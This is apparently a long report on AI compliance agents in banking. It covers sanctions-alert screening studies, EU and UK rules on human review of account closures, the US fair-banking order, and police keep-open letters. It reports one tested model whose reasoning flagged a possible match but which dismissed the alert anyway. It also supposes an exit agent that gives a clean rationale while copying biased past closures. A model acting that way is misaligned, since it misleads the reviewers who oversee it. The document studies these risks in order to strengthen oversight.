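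OFSI's blog post about the case, *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026), gives four lessons, one of which is that "Automation is not a safety net". That is fair, but the reviewer didn't catch the problem either. The post's more useful, practical advice is that front-line staff need to know when and how to escalate a concern, and to whom. If the bank had told staff this, the reviewer's misunderstanding about the UK list would probably have mattered much less.

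### What strict liability rewards

OFAC applies strict liability too. In 2014 Bank of America settled for $16.6 million over violations involving a faulty screening tool. OFAC had no information that anyone at the bank knew about the fault before October 2006, by which time some of the violations had already happened.

Banks have understandably responded by leaving confirmation to experienced people. If OFAC asks about a match, somebody must be able to explain the decision. True matches are also rare, so reviewing all of them takes little work, even with a second approval.

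But strict liability also penalizes delay, because every payment that goes out while the bank decides can be another violation. At Bank of Scotland, a correct review on the day of the PEP alert would have prevented all 24 payments. An agent could have opened the alert within minutes and looked up the customer on the current UK list, which is simpler than deciding what old news coverage implied.

A bank can act quickly and still use human judgment if it separates stopping the money from confirming the match. Software could restrict an account as soon as it finds a plausible link to a listed person, and a named employee could then decide whether the match is true. This fits the decision tiers described earlier, where an agent may hold a payment but only recommend a block. However, it would also restrict the accounts of innocent customers whose names resemble those of listed people. If Bank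 of Scotland had restricted every such account and still taken 13 days to review it, many people would have missed their rent. The restriction therefore needs a deadline, perhaps one working day.

### A wrong dismissal is the breach

Banks require a person to confirm a match much more often than they require one to dismiss it. Nasdaq Verafin, for example, lets its customers switch on automatic clearing of sanctions alerts. Banks automate dismissals mostly because of volume, since nearly all hits are false. But the customer will complain if software wrongly confirms a match, and the bank can then look again. If software wrongly dismisses one, the payment goes through, the bank has broken the law, and nobody has any reason to tell the bank. Keeping confirmation for people therefore protects customers more than it protects the bank.

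Bank of America paid $11.7 million in October 2026 to settle 475 apparent violations with OFAC, according to *Bank of America, N.A. Settles with OFAC for $11,662,930* (2026), a post on the specialist blog Mr. Sanctions. Most were payments to or through blocked foreign banks. Some went through before the bank had updated its filter, and analysts approved others after wrongly dismissing the alerts as false positives. A suppression rule released others automatically because it hid any new alert that exactly matched the criteria of one an analyst had already cleared.

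That rule could turn one person's mistake into a series of violations without anyone checking again. Such rules have a legitimate use, and OFAC has published guidance on "false hit lists" of parties that a firm has cleared after a thorough review. A rule's safety depends on that first review, so a bank should apply a stricter standard when software will repeat a dismissal than when the dismissal affects a single payment.

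Bank of America's customer screening also ranked alerts as low or medium priority even when the name and birth date exactly matched those of a blocked person. Three blocked people made 31 transactions while alerts like these waited for review. Nobody had dismissed the alerts, but the delay had the same result, so an agent that ranks sanctions alerts can do as much damage as one that closes them.

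Tests suggest that language models can handle some dismissals of false matches. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, compared models with conventional name-matching methods on 2,756 pairs of company names or street addresses. A typical hard pair is Havin Bank Limited, which is on the list, and Haven Banking Co., a different company. The models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best conventional method and detected 11% more true matches. They were also more than 10,000 times slower, so Allen and Hatfield suggest using them only for uncertain cases. The study left out individuals' names, the source of the trouble for both Ramirez and Bank of Scotland.

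*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested alerts about individuals, using 12,200 artificial customers. Of these, 1,200 were people on the UK or EU list with altered details, such as a respelled name or a slightly wrong birth date. Three models that a bank could run on its own computers then applied a written policy that let them dismiss an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else.

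For every 1,000 customers screened, the models sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent people to a human investigator. A rule that dismissed an alert only if the birth dates conflicted sent 24.4. But the models dismissed between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered an alert, while the rule dismissed none. These figures exclude 21 customers to whom Huyut had mistakenly given conflicting birth dates. All three models passed his safety test only when these customers were included.

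One model treated small date errors as conflicts, contrary to the policy. Another treated names as different because of typing errors and changes in word order. The third usually reasoned correctly that the customer could be the listed person but then dismissed the alert anyway, so a reviewer who read only its reasoning would have found nothing wrong. The models were of moderate size and ran with their reasoning mode off, so stronger ones may do better.

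Both studies suggest that language models should judge whether two names are variants of one another, which they do well and simple software does badly, and that a fixed rule should compare dates, which it can do without error. Huyut proposes combining the two but hasn't tested this. Neither the model nor the rule helps if the first screen raises no alert, as happened at Bank of Scotland. In Huyut's test, conventional matching found 90.5% of the listed people whose Cyrillic names he had respelled in the Turkish style, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names.

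Regulators have offered little guidance on how much of this work a bank may hand to AI. OFAC's September 2026 steps mention screening software but not AI, and OFSI's warning concerns automated screening in general. Allen and Hatfield work at the Federal Reserve, but their paper gives only their own views. OFAC does allow a bank to proceed if it can "reasonably determine" that a match isn't valid, but doesn't specify who or what must decide. A bank that relies on an agent to decide would need evidence of how often the agent is wrong.

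Huyut rightly argues that people should review a sample of the alerts a model dismisses rather than those it escalates, since the dismissals carry the risk. But a random sample can easily miss rare mistakes, as it can with closed money-laundering alerts. A bank would learn more by respelling the names of people on the sanctions list and counting how many get through, as Huyut did.

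## Closing a customer's account: the EU rule on human intervention and the US fair-banking order

Banks in the United States and Britain mostly choose which decisions to reserve for people. From 10 July 2027, banks in the European Union will have less choice when closing customers' accounts. The EU's 2024 Anti-Money Laundering Regulation lets a bank use AI to decide whether to accept or keep a customer, but only with "meaningful human intervention". The United States has no such rule, but its executive order on fair banking gives banks a strong reason to record why they closed each account.

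### What Article 76(5) requires

The EU rule, Article 76(5) of the regulation, covers decisions that result from automated processes or from "processes involving AI systems". That wording is broad enough to include a committee's vote on a file that an AI compliance agent assembled, so a bank can't avoid the rule just by having people vote at the end.

The bank may make such decisions on three conditions:

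- The system processes only data that the bank obtained under Chapter III of the regulation, which deals with customer due diligence.
- A person intervenes meaningfully in certain decisions about customers, to ensure that they are accurate and appropriate.
- The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicion report, the EU equivalent of a SAR.

Chapter III data includes the customer's identity, the owners of a business, the purpose of the account and the payments the bank sees while monitoring it. Data the bank bought for marketing would not qualify. The bank's own suspicion reports may not qualify either, because the duty to send them is in Chapter V. An agent that recommends closing an account because the bank has already reported the customer three times may therefore be using forbidden data.

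A bank could reply that Article 69 treats the customer's risk profile as Chapter III information, and that earlier reports are part of that profile. A court might accept this, but it would be safer to let the agent analyze the payments and have a person consider the reports.

The EU rule requires human intervention in decisions to accept, refuse or stop serving a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to raise or lower the level of due diligence. Banks could easily overlook the last of these, which means that an agent like FNBO's could not move a customer into or out of the higher-risk group by itself. The list doesn't include closing an alert or reporting a suspicion, though Article 69 separately makes the bank's compliance officer responsible for sending suspicion reports.

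The text doesn't state when the person must intervene, but the better reading is that a person must act before the account closes. On this reading, a bank couldn't close accounts automatically and offer a review only to customers who complain. The condition applies to "any decision" of the listed kinds, whether or not the customer objects, and the right to challenge is a separate condition. A review after the customer's wages have bounced also does little to ensure that the decision was appropriate.

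The rule may also help companies, because Article 76(5) gives its rights to "the customer". The EU's general privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects only individuals. If Calder Tile Imports banked in Lyon, it could probably ask for an explanation. The bank might object that the article is titled "Processing of personal data", but Calder's file would contain plenty of personal data about its owner.

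### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented.

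In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for banks to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

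The court was worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the customer would have to seek an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

This gap doesn't exist when a bank runs its own agent, but arguing that the ruling therefore doesn't apply would probably not help the bank much. If employees close nearly every account the agent marks for exit because the agent marked it, the agent has made the decision in every way that matters to the customer. A vendor that scores customers for several banks would have an even weaker argument, because its role is almost the same as SCHUFA's.

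The court didn't say how strongly a bank must draw on a score. A high rate of agreement between reviewer and agent isn't enough to decide this, because a careful reviewer will usually agree with an accurate agent. What the reviewer examined before agreeing is more informative, though harder to measure.

Article 22 and Article 76(5) overlap but are not identical. The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) reads Article 22 as not applying to decisions with significant human intervention, because they are not solely automated (*Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). A bank should therefore satisfy both rules if its reviewers really decide whether to close an account, and probably breaches both if they approve closures without real review.

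Article 76(5) doesn't list freezing an account among the decisions that need a person, but an automatic freeze that stops someone from paying rent could still affect them significantly enough to fall under Article 22. The bank would then need one of that article's three exceptions.

Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it from an individual right into a set of conditions for automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Banks would still need to involve a person when closing a customer's account, because a different regulation requires it.

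### What makes the intervention meaningful

The Anti-Money Laundering Regulation doesn't define "meaningful" human intervention. The best available guide is what data-protection authorities have written about the same idea under privacy law, although none of it was meant specifically for account closures.

The most detailed text is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft that the Dutch authority followed with final guidance in July 2025. According to the draft, reviewers should consider all the relevant facts, including those the algorithm never had. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a reviewer sees that the worker had been at the dentist. If reviewers can't add facts like this, the decision may still count as solely automated. Someone who reviews account closures therefore needs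 to be able to contact the customer, and shouldn't have to rely on the file the agent assembled.

The draft also warns that what reviewers see first affects their judgment, and that they are more likely to consider somebody a risk if they see a risk score. It adds that human intervention may mean less when a person only checks a finished output. Both points support putting account closures in tier 4 of the scheme described earlier, where an agent supplies evidence but may not recommend an outcome.

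The Dutch authority sets no minimum time for a review, but it warns that the less time reviewers have, the less meaningful their intervention becomes. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a maximum workload for each shift. The Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and wrote the checklist for them as a self-assessment rather than a test of compliance. For decisions with legal effects or a high impact, the checklist includes independent review by more than one person and a procedure for settling disagreements. A bank's exit committee meets this standard only if its members read the file separately before they discuss it.

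Reviewers also need the authority to disagree, and formal permission may not be enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centers used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories, and advisers could officially override it. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* explains that heavy workloads, poor training and pressure from the organization often prevented them from doing so. According to the Dutch draft, the staff handbook also warned advisers that the system recorded every change. They rarely overrode the algorithm because they feared punishment for mistakes.

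The same fear could easily affect decisions to close bank accounts. If a reviewer rejects a recommendation to close a suspicious customer's account and the customer turns out to be a criminal, the reviewer's name is on the decision. But a reviewer who wrongly agrees to close an account will probably never hear about the mistake.

This creates a problem for the EDPS checklist, under which an institution records and analyzes every override. The records are useful, but if the institution scrutinizes only disagreements, reviewers will learn to agree. A bank could reduce this pressure by requiring a written reason whether a reviewer accepts or rejects a recommendation, and by auditing both kinds of decision.

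The UK has moved in the opposite direction from Article 76(5). In February 2026 it replaced its version of Article 22 with one that generally allows automated decisions if the organization provides safeguards (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, 2026). Customers can still ask for human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, began consulting on new guidance in March, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

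### Accounts that software closed

The closest cases on automated closure come from ride-hailing. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The authority counted temporary deactivations for suspected fraud as automated decisions because they happened without any human intervention, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement from CNIL, the French regulator that first received the complaint. Drivers couldn't earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about how it made these decisions.

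Uber is appealing, so the decision could change. A spokesperson said the company's policies include human reviews, Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The decision should still worry any bank that automatically freezes accounts over suspected fraud, since even a temporary loss of access was enough for a fine.

In an earlier Dutch case, Uber said that its employees had reviewed its decisions to permanently remove drivers for alleged fraud. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was not satisfied that this review was much more than symbolic, and the drivers had had no chance to give their side before they were removed. A bank in the same position would need evidence of what its reviewers did, as HSBC needed evidence of what its nominated officer had suspected about Shah.

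In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 after algorithms rejected applicants without human oversight, though the case did not involve account closures. The company also failed to explain the rejections properly when applicants asked, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's €492,000 Fine* (2025).

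### Why the AI Act adds little

The human oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act does not cover monitoring customers for money laundering. The requirement, in Article 14, applies only to high-risk AI systems, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include this monitoring. For the systems it does cover, Article 14 requires that people be able to override and stop them, and it specifically mentions automation bias.

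The nearest entry covers AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness, with an exception for AI that detects financial fraud. A bank doesn't need the exception for an agent that looks only for money laundering, because that agent doesn't assess creditworthiness. But if the bank also used the agent's output to decide on loans, the agent would be helping to assess creditworthiness, and the bank could hardly defend this as fraud detection.

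Amendments in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, until December 2027. They also softened a duty that applies to AI more widely. Organizations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI, but under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they must take measures to support that understanding. For an exit reviewer, Article 76(5) is therefore a much more important protection than the AI Act. The EU's data protection authorities and the Commission promised joint guidelines for 2026 on how the AI Act fits with privacy law, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

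### The US order on fair banking

A US bank can generally close a business account for any lawful reason, and it doesn't have to tell the customer why. Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which President Trump signed on 7 August 2025, makes some reasons much riskier for the bank.

The order targets "politicized or unlawful debanking". A bank does this if it restricts someone's services because of their political or religious beliefs, or because it disfavors their lawful business for political reasons. Under the order, banks should instead rely on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses".

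The executive order instructs government agencies, so it doesn't directly bind private banks. It told the banking regulators to find banks that had engaged in such debanking and to take action against them, including fines where appropriate. It also told the regulators to remove reputation risk, the danger that a customer's bad name will damage the bank's, from their guidance and manuals. Banks had sometimes cited this risk when they closed accounts.

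In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a rule to stop their examiners from criticizing banks over reputation risk. In December the OCC published preliminary findings that the nine largest national banks had restricted some lawful industries or required extra approvals for them between 2020 and 2023. These industries included oil and gas, coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets.

A bank may still close an account over suspected money laundering. But it may have to convince a regulator that this was the real reason, perhaps years later and after the customer has claimed the closure was political. "High-risk industry" would be a poor record because it describes a whole group of customers. A better record would give the evidence specific to Calder, such as "Eleven cash deposits just under $10,000, and no invoices to support the owner's explanation." The bank can show its examiners any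 SAR about Calder, so they can compare the stated reason with the evidence.

Good records matter more when a bank uses an agent, because the agent may use a forbidden reason without anyone intending it. If it searches the news about a customer, it will find political coverage along with criminal charges. The triage system that Torres and colleagues tested retrieves similar past cases to support its recommendations. An exit agent that worked this way at one of those nine banks could retrieve closures from 2020 to 2023 and copy the distinctions the OCC criticized. It might mention only cash or foreign payments in its written rationale, so a reviewer who read one case at a time would see nothing wrong. The bank would have to compare exits across industries to notice the pattern.

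Bank trade groups responded to the order by blaming regulators, and they have a point. A bank that keeps a suspicious customer risks severe criticism from its examiners, so it is unfair to blame every closure on the bank's politics. A specific reason for each closure also helps because it shows when the pressure to close the account came from anti-money-laundering rules.

### Longer notice in Britain

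For contracts made since 28 April 2026, UK banks must generally give customers at least 90 days' notice before closing a payment account, up from two months. They must also explain the closure in writing, in enough detail for the customer to understand it, and tell the customer how to complain.

There are exceptions for crime. A bank can close an account sooner if, for example, it reasonably believes that someone is using it for serious crime. It doesn't have to give reasons if doing so would be unlawful, as when the explanation would tip off a suspect. Most closures over suspected money laundering will probably fall under one of these exceptions, so the customers affected are the least likely to get an explanation, though they need one most. They can still complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can look at a bank's evidence in confidence.

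The rule followed a dispute over a decision made by people, not software. In 2023 the private bank Coutts decided to close the accounts of the politician Nigel Farage. He used a data-protection request to obtain the bank's internal papers, which showed that a committee had discussed his political views. Human involvement didn't keep those views out of the decision, but the committee's written record allowed Farage to find out that they had been discussed.

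### One exit after three suspicion reports

Ilse Vermaat, an invented sole trader in Rotterdam, sells used kitchen equipment to restaurants. Between October 2027 and June 2028, she makes 25 cash deposits of €8,000 to €9,500, totaling €214,000. Under the new regulation, banks must report cash deposits above €10,000 to the financial intelligence unit, so her deposits look like an attempt to avoid being reported. Her bank sends suspicion reports in November, February and May. In June, an agent recommends closing her account and gives the three reports as its main reason.

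The reviewer opens the reports. The November report covers the first nine deposits, the February report repeats those and adds eight, and the May report repeats all 17 and adds another eight. The bank has reported the same suspicion three times. If agents had also drafted the reports, the bank's software would have produced the suspicion and then counted it as evidence.

The number of reports is still useful because it shows that the activity continued. Under the FFIEC manual, US banks should have a procedure for repeated SARs, including criteria for when to close the account. But repeated reports should prompt a new review of the customer, and they can't replace that review.

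The reviewer asks Vermaat where the cash came from. She sends invoices for €64,200, or 30% of the total, and says her other buyers didn't want receipts. The bank can't verify the remaining €149,800.

This gives the bank a reason it can explain. Article 21 of the regulation, *Inability to comply with the requirement to apply customer due diligence measures* (2024), requires a bank to end a relationship if it can't carry out the necessary checks. The reviewer considers a limit on cash deposits, concludes it wouldn't explain the money already in the account, and recommends closure. A second reviewer reads the file independently and agrees.

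| Part of the case | What the reviewer should see | What the bank may tell Vermaat | What the file should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposits | All 25, with dates and branches | Which ones it can't verify | The transaction records |
| Her explanation | Her own words and the original invoices | Which documents are missing | Copies, and the dates of each request |
| Suspicion reports | The full text of all three | Nothing | Copies, and the assessment behind each one |
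| Contact with the authorities | Any instructions or requests about the account | Nothing that could reveal a report or an investigation | The request and the bank's answer |
| The agent's work | Its sources first, and its recommendation last | In general terms, that the bank uses AI in customer checks | The output, and anything the reviewer corrected |
| Effect of closing | Wages, loan payments and alternatives to closure | The closing date, and how to challenge the decision | Why a cash limit was not enough |
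| The decision | The policy that applies | That it could not verify €149,800 | A reason in the reviewer's own words |

Much of the last column is required by law, and some of it is good practice. Article 21 requires a bank to record its decision and justification when it ends a relationship because it couldn't complete its checks. Article 77 requires the bank to record each assessment of suspicious activity, whether or not it sends a report, and to keep that record for five years after the relationship ends.

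Under Article 73, the bank may not reveal that it has assessed the customer's transactions for suspicion, that it has sent a report, or that an analysis of possible money laundering is or may be under way. It can tell all its customers in a general notice that it uses AI, but a letter stating that the AI agent had detected structuring would break this secrecy rule.

The letter about missing invoices is honest only if the bank would have closed the account for that reason alone. The reviewer should check whether the bank keeps other traders as customers when their records are equally poor. If it does, the suspicion was the real reason, and Vermaat could spend months finding invoices that won't change the result.

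Suppose instead that she had produced every invoice and the bank still suspected her, perhaps because the restaurants barely existed. Article 76(5) would entitle her to an explanation of the exit, but the secrecy rule would prevent the bank from giving the main reason. The exception for suspicion reports doesn't clearly settle this conflict, because she would be challenging the closure, not the report. As a partial solution, someone who took no part in the decision, may see the reports and has the power to reopen the account could consider her challenge. That person would test the bank's reason, although she still wouldn't learn it.

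### The bank's risk and the customer's access

Banks have good reasons to close accounts. A customer who is laundering money does harm through the bank every day the account stays open, and no bank can investigate as thoroughly as the police. TD Bank's penalty shows how expensive keeping suspicious customers too long can be. If a bank had to prove a crime before closing any account, it would have to keep many customers it reasonably distrusts.

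Closing an account can also harm people outside the bank. EU law gives consumers a right to a basic payment account, subject to anti-money-laundering checks, but a business like Vermaat's doesn't have that right. If other banks refuse her too, she may have to close a lawful business or run it entirely in cash, where nobody can monitor it. A real criminal may move to a bank that knows less about them.

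A bank will tend to close too many accounts because it bears most of the losses from keeping a bad customer and few of the losses from dropping a good one. A compliance agent can make this worse by speeding up closures. When an investigator needed two days to prepare a closure, the bank had a practical reason to leave doubtful cases alone. If an agent can prepare a hundred files overnight, that reason disappears, and human review is one of the few things left to slow the bank down.

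Software can hold money at once and leave the decision about the account to a person, as it can with a possible sanctions match. A hold therefore meets the need for speed, which is the best argument for letting an agent close accounts alone, especially when stolen money will leave the account within minutes. The Uber decision suggests that even the hold needs prompt human review if it cuts off somebody's income.

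European regulators still have to explain how banks should strike this balance. By 10 July 2027, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority and the European Banking Authority must issue joint guidelines that cover the kinds of customers banks most often drop as too risky. The guidelines could usefully say that a reviewer must be free to keep a customer the agent wants to close, and that a bank should not punish a reviewer who kept a customer for good reasons and turned out to be wrong.

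## Answering law enforcement: the keep-open letter

Sometimes it is the police who want a bank to keep a customer that it plans to drop. Perrin Lake Rentals, an invented company with an account at a US bank, takes deposits for vacation houses. In ten weeks 60 people send it about $2,000 each, and nearly all the money leaves for a foreign account within two days. Three of the senders tell the bank that the houses don't exist. The bank files a SAR, and its compliance agent recommends closing the account. (This bank lets its agent recommend exits, which the decision tiers described earlier would not allow.)

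On Tuesday 2 June a man phones the bank, says he is a city detective, and asks it to leave the account open. Civic Research Institute's *When Law Enforcement Requests That a Suspicious Account Remain Open* (2007) explains that such calls come after a bank mentions in its SAR that it will close the account. An agency asks the bank to wait because the customer would probably move the money offshore, where nobody can monitor it.

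The agent had drafted a sentence like that in Perrin's SAR. No committee had voted on the closure, so the agent had told the police about a decision nobody had made yet.

### What the letter must contain

When law enforcement asks a bank to keep an account open, the bank should ask for a written request, according to FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007). If the request comes from a state or local agency, a supervisor there or an attorney in a prosecutor's office should sign it. If it comes from a federal agency, a supervisory agent or a Justice Department attorney should sign. The letter should state its purpose, such as monitoring the account, and how long it lasts, which can be up to six months, after which the agency can ask again. FinCEN recommends that the bank keep the letter for at least five years after it expires, though the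 Bank Secrecy Act doesn't require this.

Congress added more conditions in section 6306 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, codified in the U.S. Code as *Safe harbor with respect to keep open directives*, which protects banks from liability when they honor these requests. Before sending the letter, a federal agency must notify FinCEN, while a state, tribal or local agency must get FinCEN's concurrence. The letter must include a termination date. Within two business days of sending it, the agency must give FinCEN a copy and report whether the bank has agreed.

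The Act also required the Treasury to issue guidance on what a keep-open request must contain. FinCEN's *The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020*, a list of the bureau's actions under the Act, has no entry for such guidance. Banks therefore still use the 2007 text as a checklist, although it predates the safe harbor and doesn't mention FinCEN's concurrence. A bank that followed it exactly could still have no protection if the police department that sent the letter never contacted FinCEN. The bank can't tell this from the letter, so it should ask for written proof of the concurrence.

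An agent can check a letter against these requirements in seconds. When the detective emails one on Friday 5 June, the agent finds that he signed it himself, gave no end date and attached nothing from FinCEN. The bank sends it back. On Monday 8 June a new letter arrives with a lieutenant's signature, FinCEN's concurrence and a termination date of 31 August.

### What the safe harbor leaves exposed

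A bank that keeps an account open as requested in a keep-open letter isn't liable for doing so under the main part of the Bank Secrecy Act. Federal and state agencies can't take adverse supervisory action under that law against the bank "solely for maintaining" the account. A section in title 12 of the U.S. Code (2023) gives the same protection under a related chapter on bank records.

This leaves several risks:

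- **Days outside the letter:** The protection starts on the date of the request and ends on its termination date. It doesn't cover the weeks before the detective called, and a phone call doesn't start it.
- **Reporting:** The bank must still file SARs on Perrin. An examiner can't criticize it just for keeping the account, but can criticize it for failing to report what happened there.
- **Other laws:** The safe harbor doesn't extend to sanctions law or the criminal money-laundering statutes. If Perrin's owner turned out to be on OFAC's list, the bank would have to block the money whatever the letter asked.
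- **Victims:** People who lose money through the account can still sue.

The last risk is the most serious here. At the same rate as before, 72 more people would send Perrin about $144,000 in total during the letter's twelve weeks. *SARs Do Not Need to Be Filed At the First Sign*, a post on the law firm Ballard Spahr's blog Money Laundering News, points out that a keep-open letter puts the bank on notice that its customer may be committing a crime. The letter protects the bank from its regulator, but it could also help a victim show that the bank knew about the fraud.

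### Whether to keep the account

A bank may decline a law enforcement request to keep an account open. In January 2021, FinCEN and the banking agencies published answers stating that examiners should not criticize a bank solely for keeping an account open at the request of law enforcement, or for closing it. NCUA (2021), the federal credit union regulator, published the same answers and noted that they did not change any legal requirement.

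The argument for closing Perrin's account is that the bank would otherwise help to take money from 72 people, but closing it may not protect them. The owner could open an account next week at a bank that has no reason to be suspicious and go on taking deposits for a year. If keeping the account open for twelve weeks produces records that lead to an arrest, fewer people may lose money overall. Which outcome is more likely depends on facts the police know and the bank doesn't, such as whether the police have identified the owner.

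A banker therefore has to talk to the detective, and could ask why he needs twelve weeks, whether the police can seize the money before it goes abroad, and whether anyone will warn the people sending deposits. Ballard Spahr's lawyers note that investigators sometimes want as much evidence as possible without considering what the target is still doing to his victims. Asking about the victims may change the plan. If the police could manage with four weeks, about 24 people would send $48,000.

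Once the bank has agreed to keep the account open, an agent can count the new senders each week, estimate their losses, record where the money goes and draft the next SAR. The FFIEC manual allows a bank to report continuing activity after a 90-day review, within 120 days of the previous SAR, although it now refers examiners to newer answers on this subject. If the bank filed its report on Perrin on 28 May, the next would be due by 25 September, more than three weeks after the letter expired. The manual also allows earlier reports, and the bank should file one here because the police need the information while the account is open.

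The bank also doesn't have to keep the account open for the full twelve weeks. The committee could set its own limit, such as a further $50,000 in deposits, and meet again if the agent reports that Perrin has reached it. Having a person call the detective before anyone acts is safer than letting software close the account automatically, because an automatic closure might come the day before an arrest.

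The letter expires on 31 August. The agent warned the bank two weeks earlier, but the detective doesn't ask for an extension until 2 September. A new letter wouldn't cover the days in between. The committee learns that the police still can't seize the money, declines the request, and closes the account.

### Requests that leave less choice

A keep-open letter is unusual because the bank can refuse it. Most official requests are compulsory, and a person at the bank mainly decides what they cover.

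A bank that receives a grand jury subpoena must produce the records or challenge the subpoena in court. An agent can find the statements, signature cards and emails much faster than a clerk can, but knowing what to leave out is harder. If one of Perrin's victims sues and the victim's lawyer subpoenas "all documents concerning the account", the bank must refuse to produce the SAR. Under the FFIEC manual, it should also notify FinCEN and its regulator of the request. Whether a SAR exists is itself confidential, so an agent would break the law by listing "one suspicious activity report, withheld" or by replying that there were none.

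National security letters, the secret demands for records described earlier, need stricter handling. They are so confidential that bank examiners don't review individual letters. A bank should probably keep them out of any document collection its agents can search. Otherwise an agent drafting a SAR about the same customer might find one and mention it.

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets investigators ask many banks at once whether they have dealt with a suspect. Under federal regulations (eCFR), law enforcement agencies, including some foreign ones, send these requests to FinCEN, which contacts the banks. Each bank then searches its records for accounts or transactions involving the people and companies on FinCEN's list and has two weeks to report any matches.

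Of all these requests, the 314(a) request suits an agent best. FinCEN has already checked who is asking, the rule defines the search, and the bank's answer is little more than confirmation of a match. As with sanctions alerts, the hard part is deciding whether a customer with a similar name is the same person. A person should review doubtful matches, since a wrong one could bring investigators to an innocent customer. A match also doesn't settle whether to keep the customer. FinCEN recommends that a bank that learns of an investigation through a 314(a) request or a subpoena contact law enforcement before deciding anything about the account.

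In the UK, investigators can ask a judge for a production order under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002. The judge must be satisfied, among other things, that the material is likely to be of substantial value to the investigation. The bank normally has seven days to hand over the material. It can't refuse, but it can ask the court to vary an order that is too broad. An agent could estimate how many documents an order covers and how many concern other customers, and a lawyer could use those figures to decide whether to ask for a narrower order.

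A British bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime needs consent to make it, as HSBC needed for Jayesh Shah's payments. The National Crime Agency has seven working days to answer, starting with the first working day after the report. If the agency doesn't reply in that time, the bank may treat this as consent. If the agency refuses, the bank must wait another 31 days, and a court can extend this by up to 186 days so investigators have time to seize the money.

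The wait for consent can vary, as it did for Shah's three completed payments. Consent for the first came on the seventh working day, the last day allowed, while the others took five and two working days.

Software is ideal for counting the days if it has the right calendar. If a bank reports on Thursday 17 December 2026, the seventh working day is 30 December, because Christmas Day and the following Monday are public holidays. An agent that excluded only weekends would release the money on 29 December instead of 31 December.

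A nominated officer who lets a suspected payment go ahead without consent, or before the waiting period ends, can personally face up to five years in prison. An agent can hold the payment and report that the waiting period has ended, but the officer has good reason to check the date before releasing the payment.

Since July 2025, banks have not needed consent to make a payment under £3,000 from a suspected customer's account, which is a simple rule for an agent to apply. The rule wouldn't have helped Shah's former employee, whose $7,282.50 was worth nearly £4,000 at the time.

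| Request | Can the bank refuse? | What an agent can do | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-open letter | Yes | Check the letter, track its dates and count new victims | Verifying the sender, talking to the officer, deciding to keep or close |
| Subpoena | Only by challenging it in court | Find and organize records | Judging the scope and withholding any SAR |
| Section 314(a) search | No | Search the records and track the two-week deadline | Resolving doubtful matches |
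| UK production order | Only by asking the court to change it | Find records and estimate the scope | Deciding whether the order is too broad |
| UK consent procedure | The bank makes the request | Hold the payment and count the days | Deciding to ask, and authorizing the payment |

### Forged requests

The bank should also have asked whether the man who called on 2 June was really a detective. In 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple and Meta had given customers' addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses to hackers who posed as police and sent forged emergency data requests. Police use these requests when they believe someone is in immediate danger and there is no time to go to court. In November 2024 the FBI warned American companies that criminals were sending forged requests from hacked government email accounts.

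These cases involved technology companies, but banks have a similar weakness. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Supporting Documentation* (2007) clarifies that the police can request the documents behind a SAR without a subpoena. No judge reviews these requests, so the customer's main protection is the bank's own check of who is asking. If an impostor passes that check, the bank may tell a criminal that it has reported him.

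A customer could also forge a keep-open letter. If Perrin's owner guessed that the bank was about to close the account, a fake letter from the police might keep it open for six months. The fake letter would not protect the bank, because the safe harbor applies only to requests from real agencies.

An agent can compare the letterhead, case number and sender's address with earlier requests, and may notice inconsistencies that a busy employee would miss. But a message from a hacked police account passes most of these checks because the address is real. A better check is to look up the police department's number independently, call, and ask for the lieutenant who signed the letter. The bank can also ask FinCEN, which should have heard of the request before the letter arrived.

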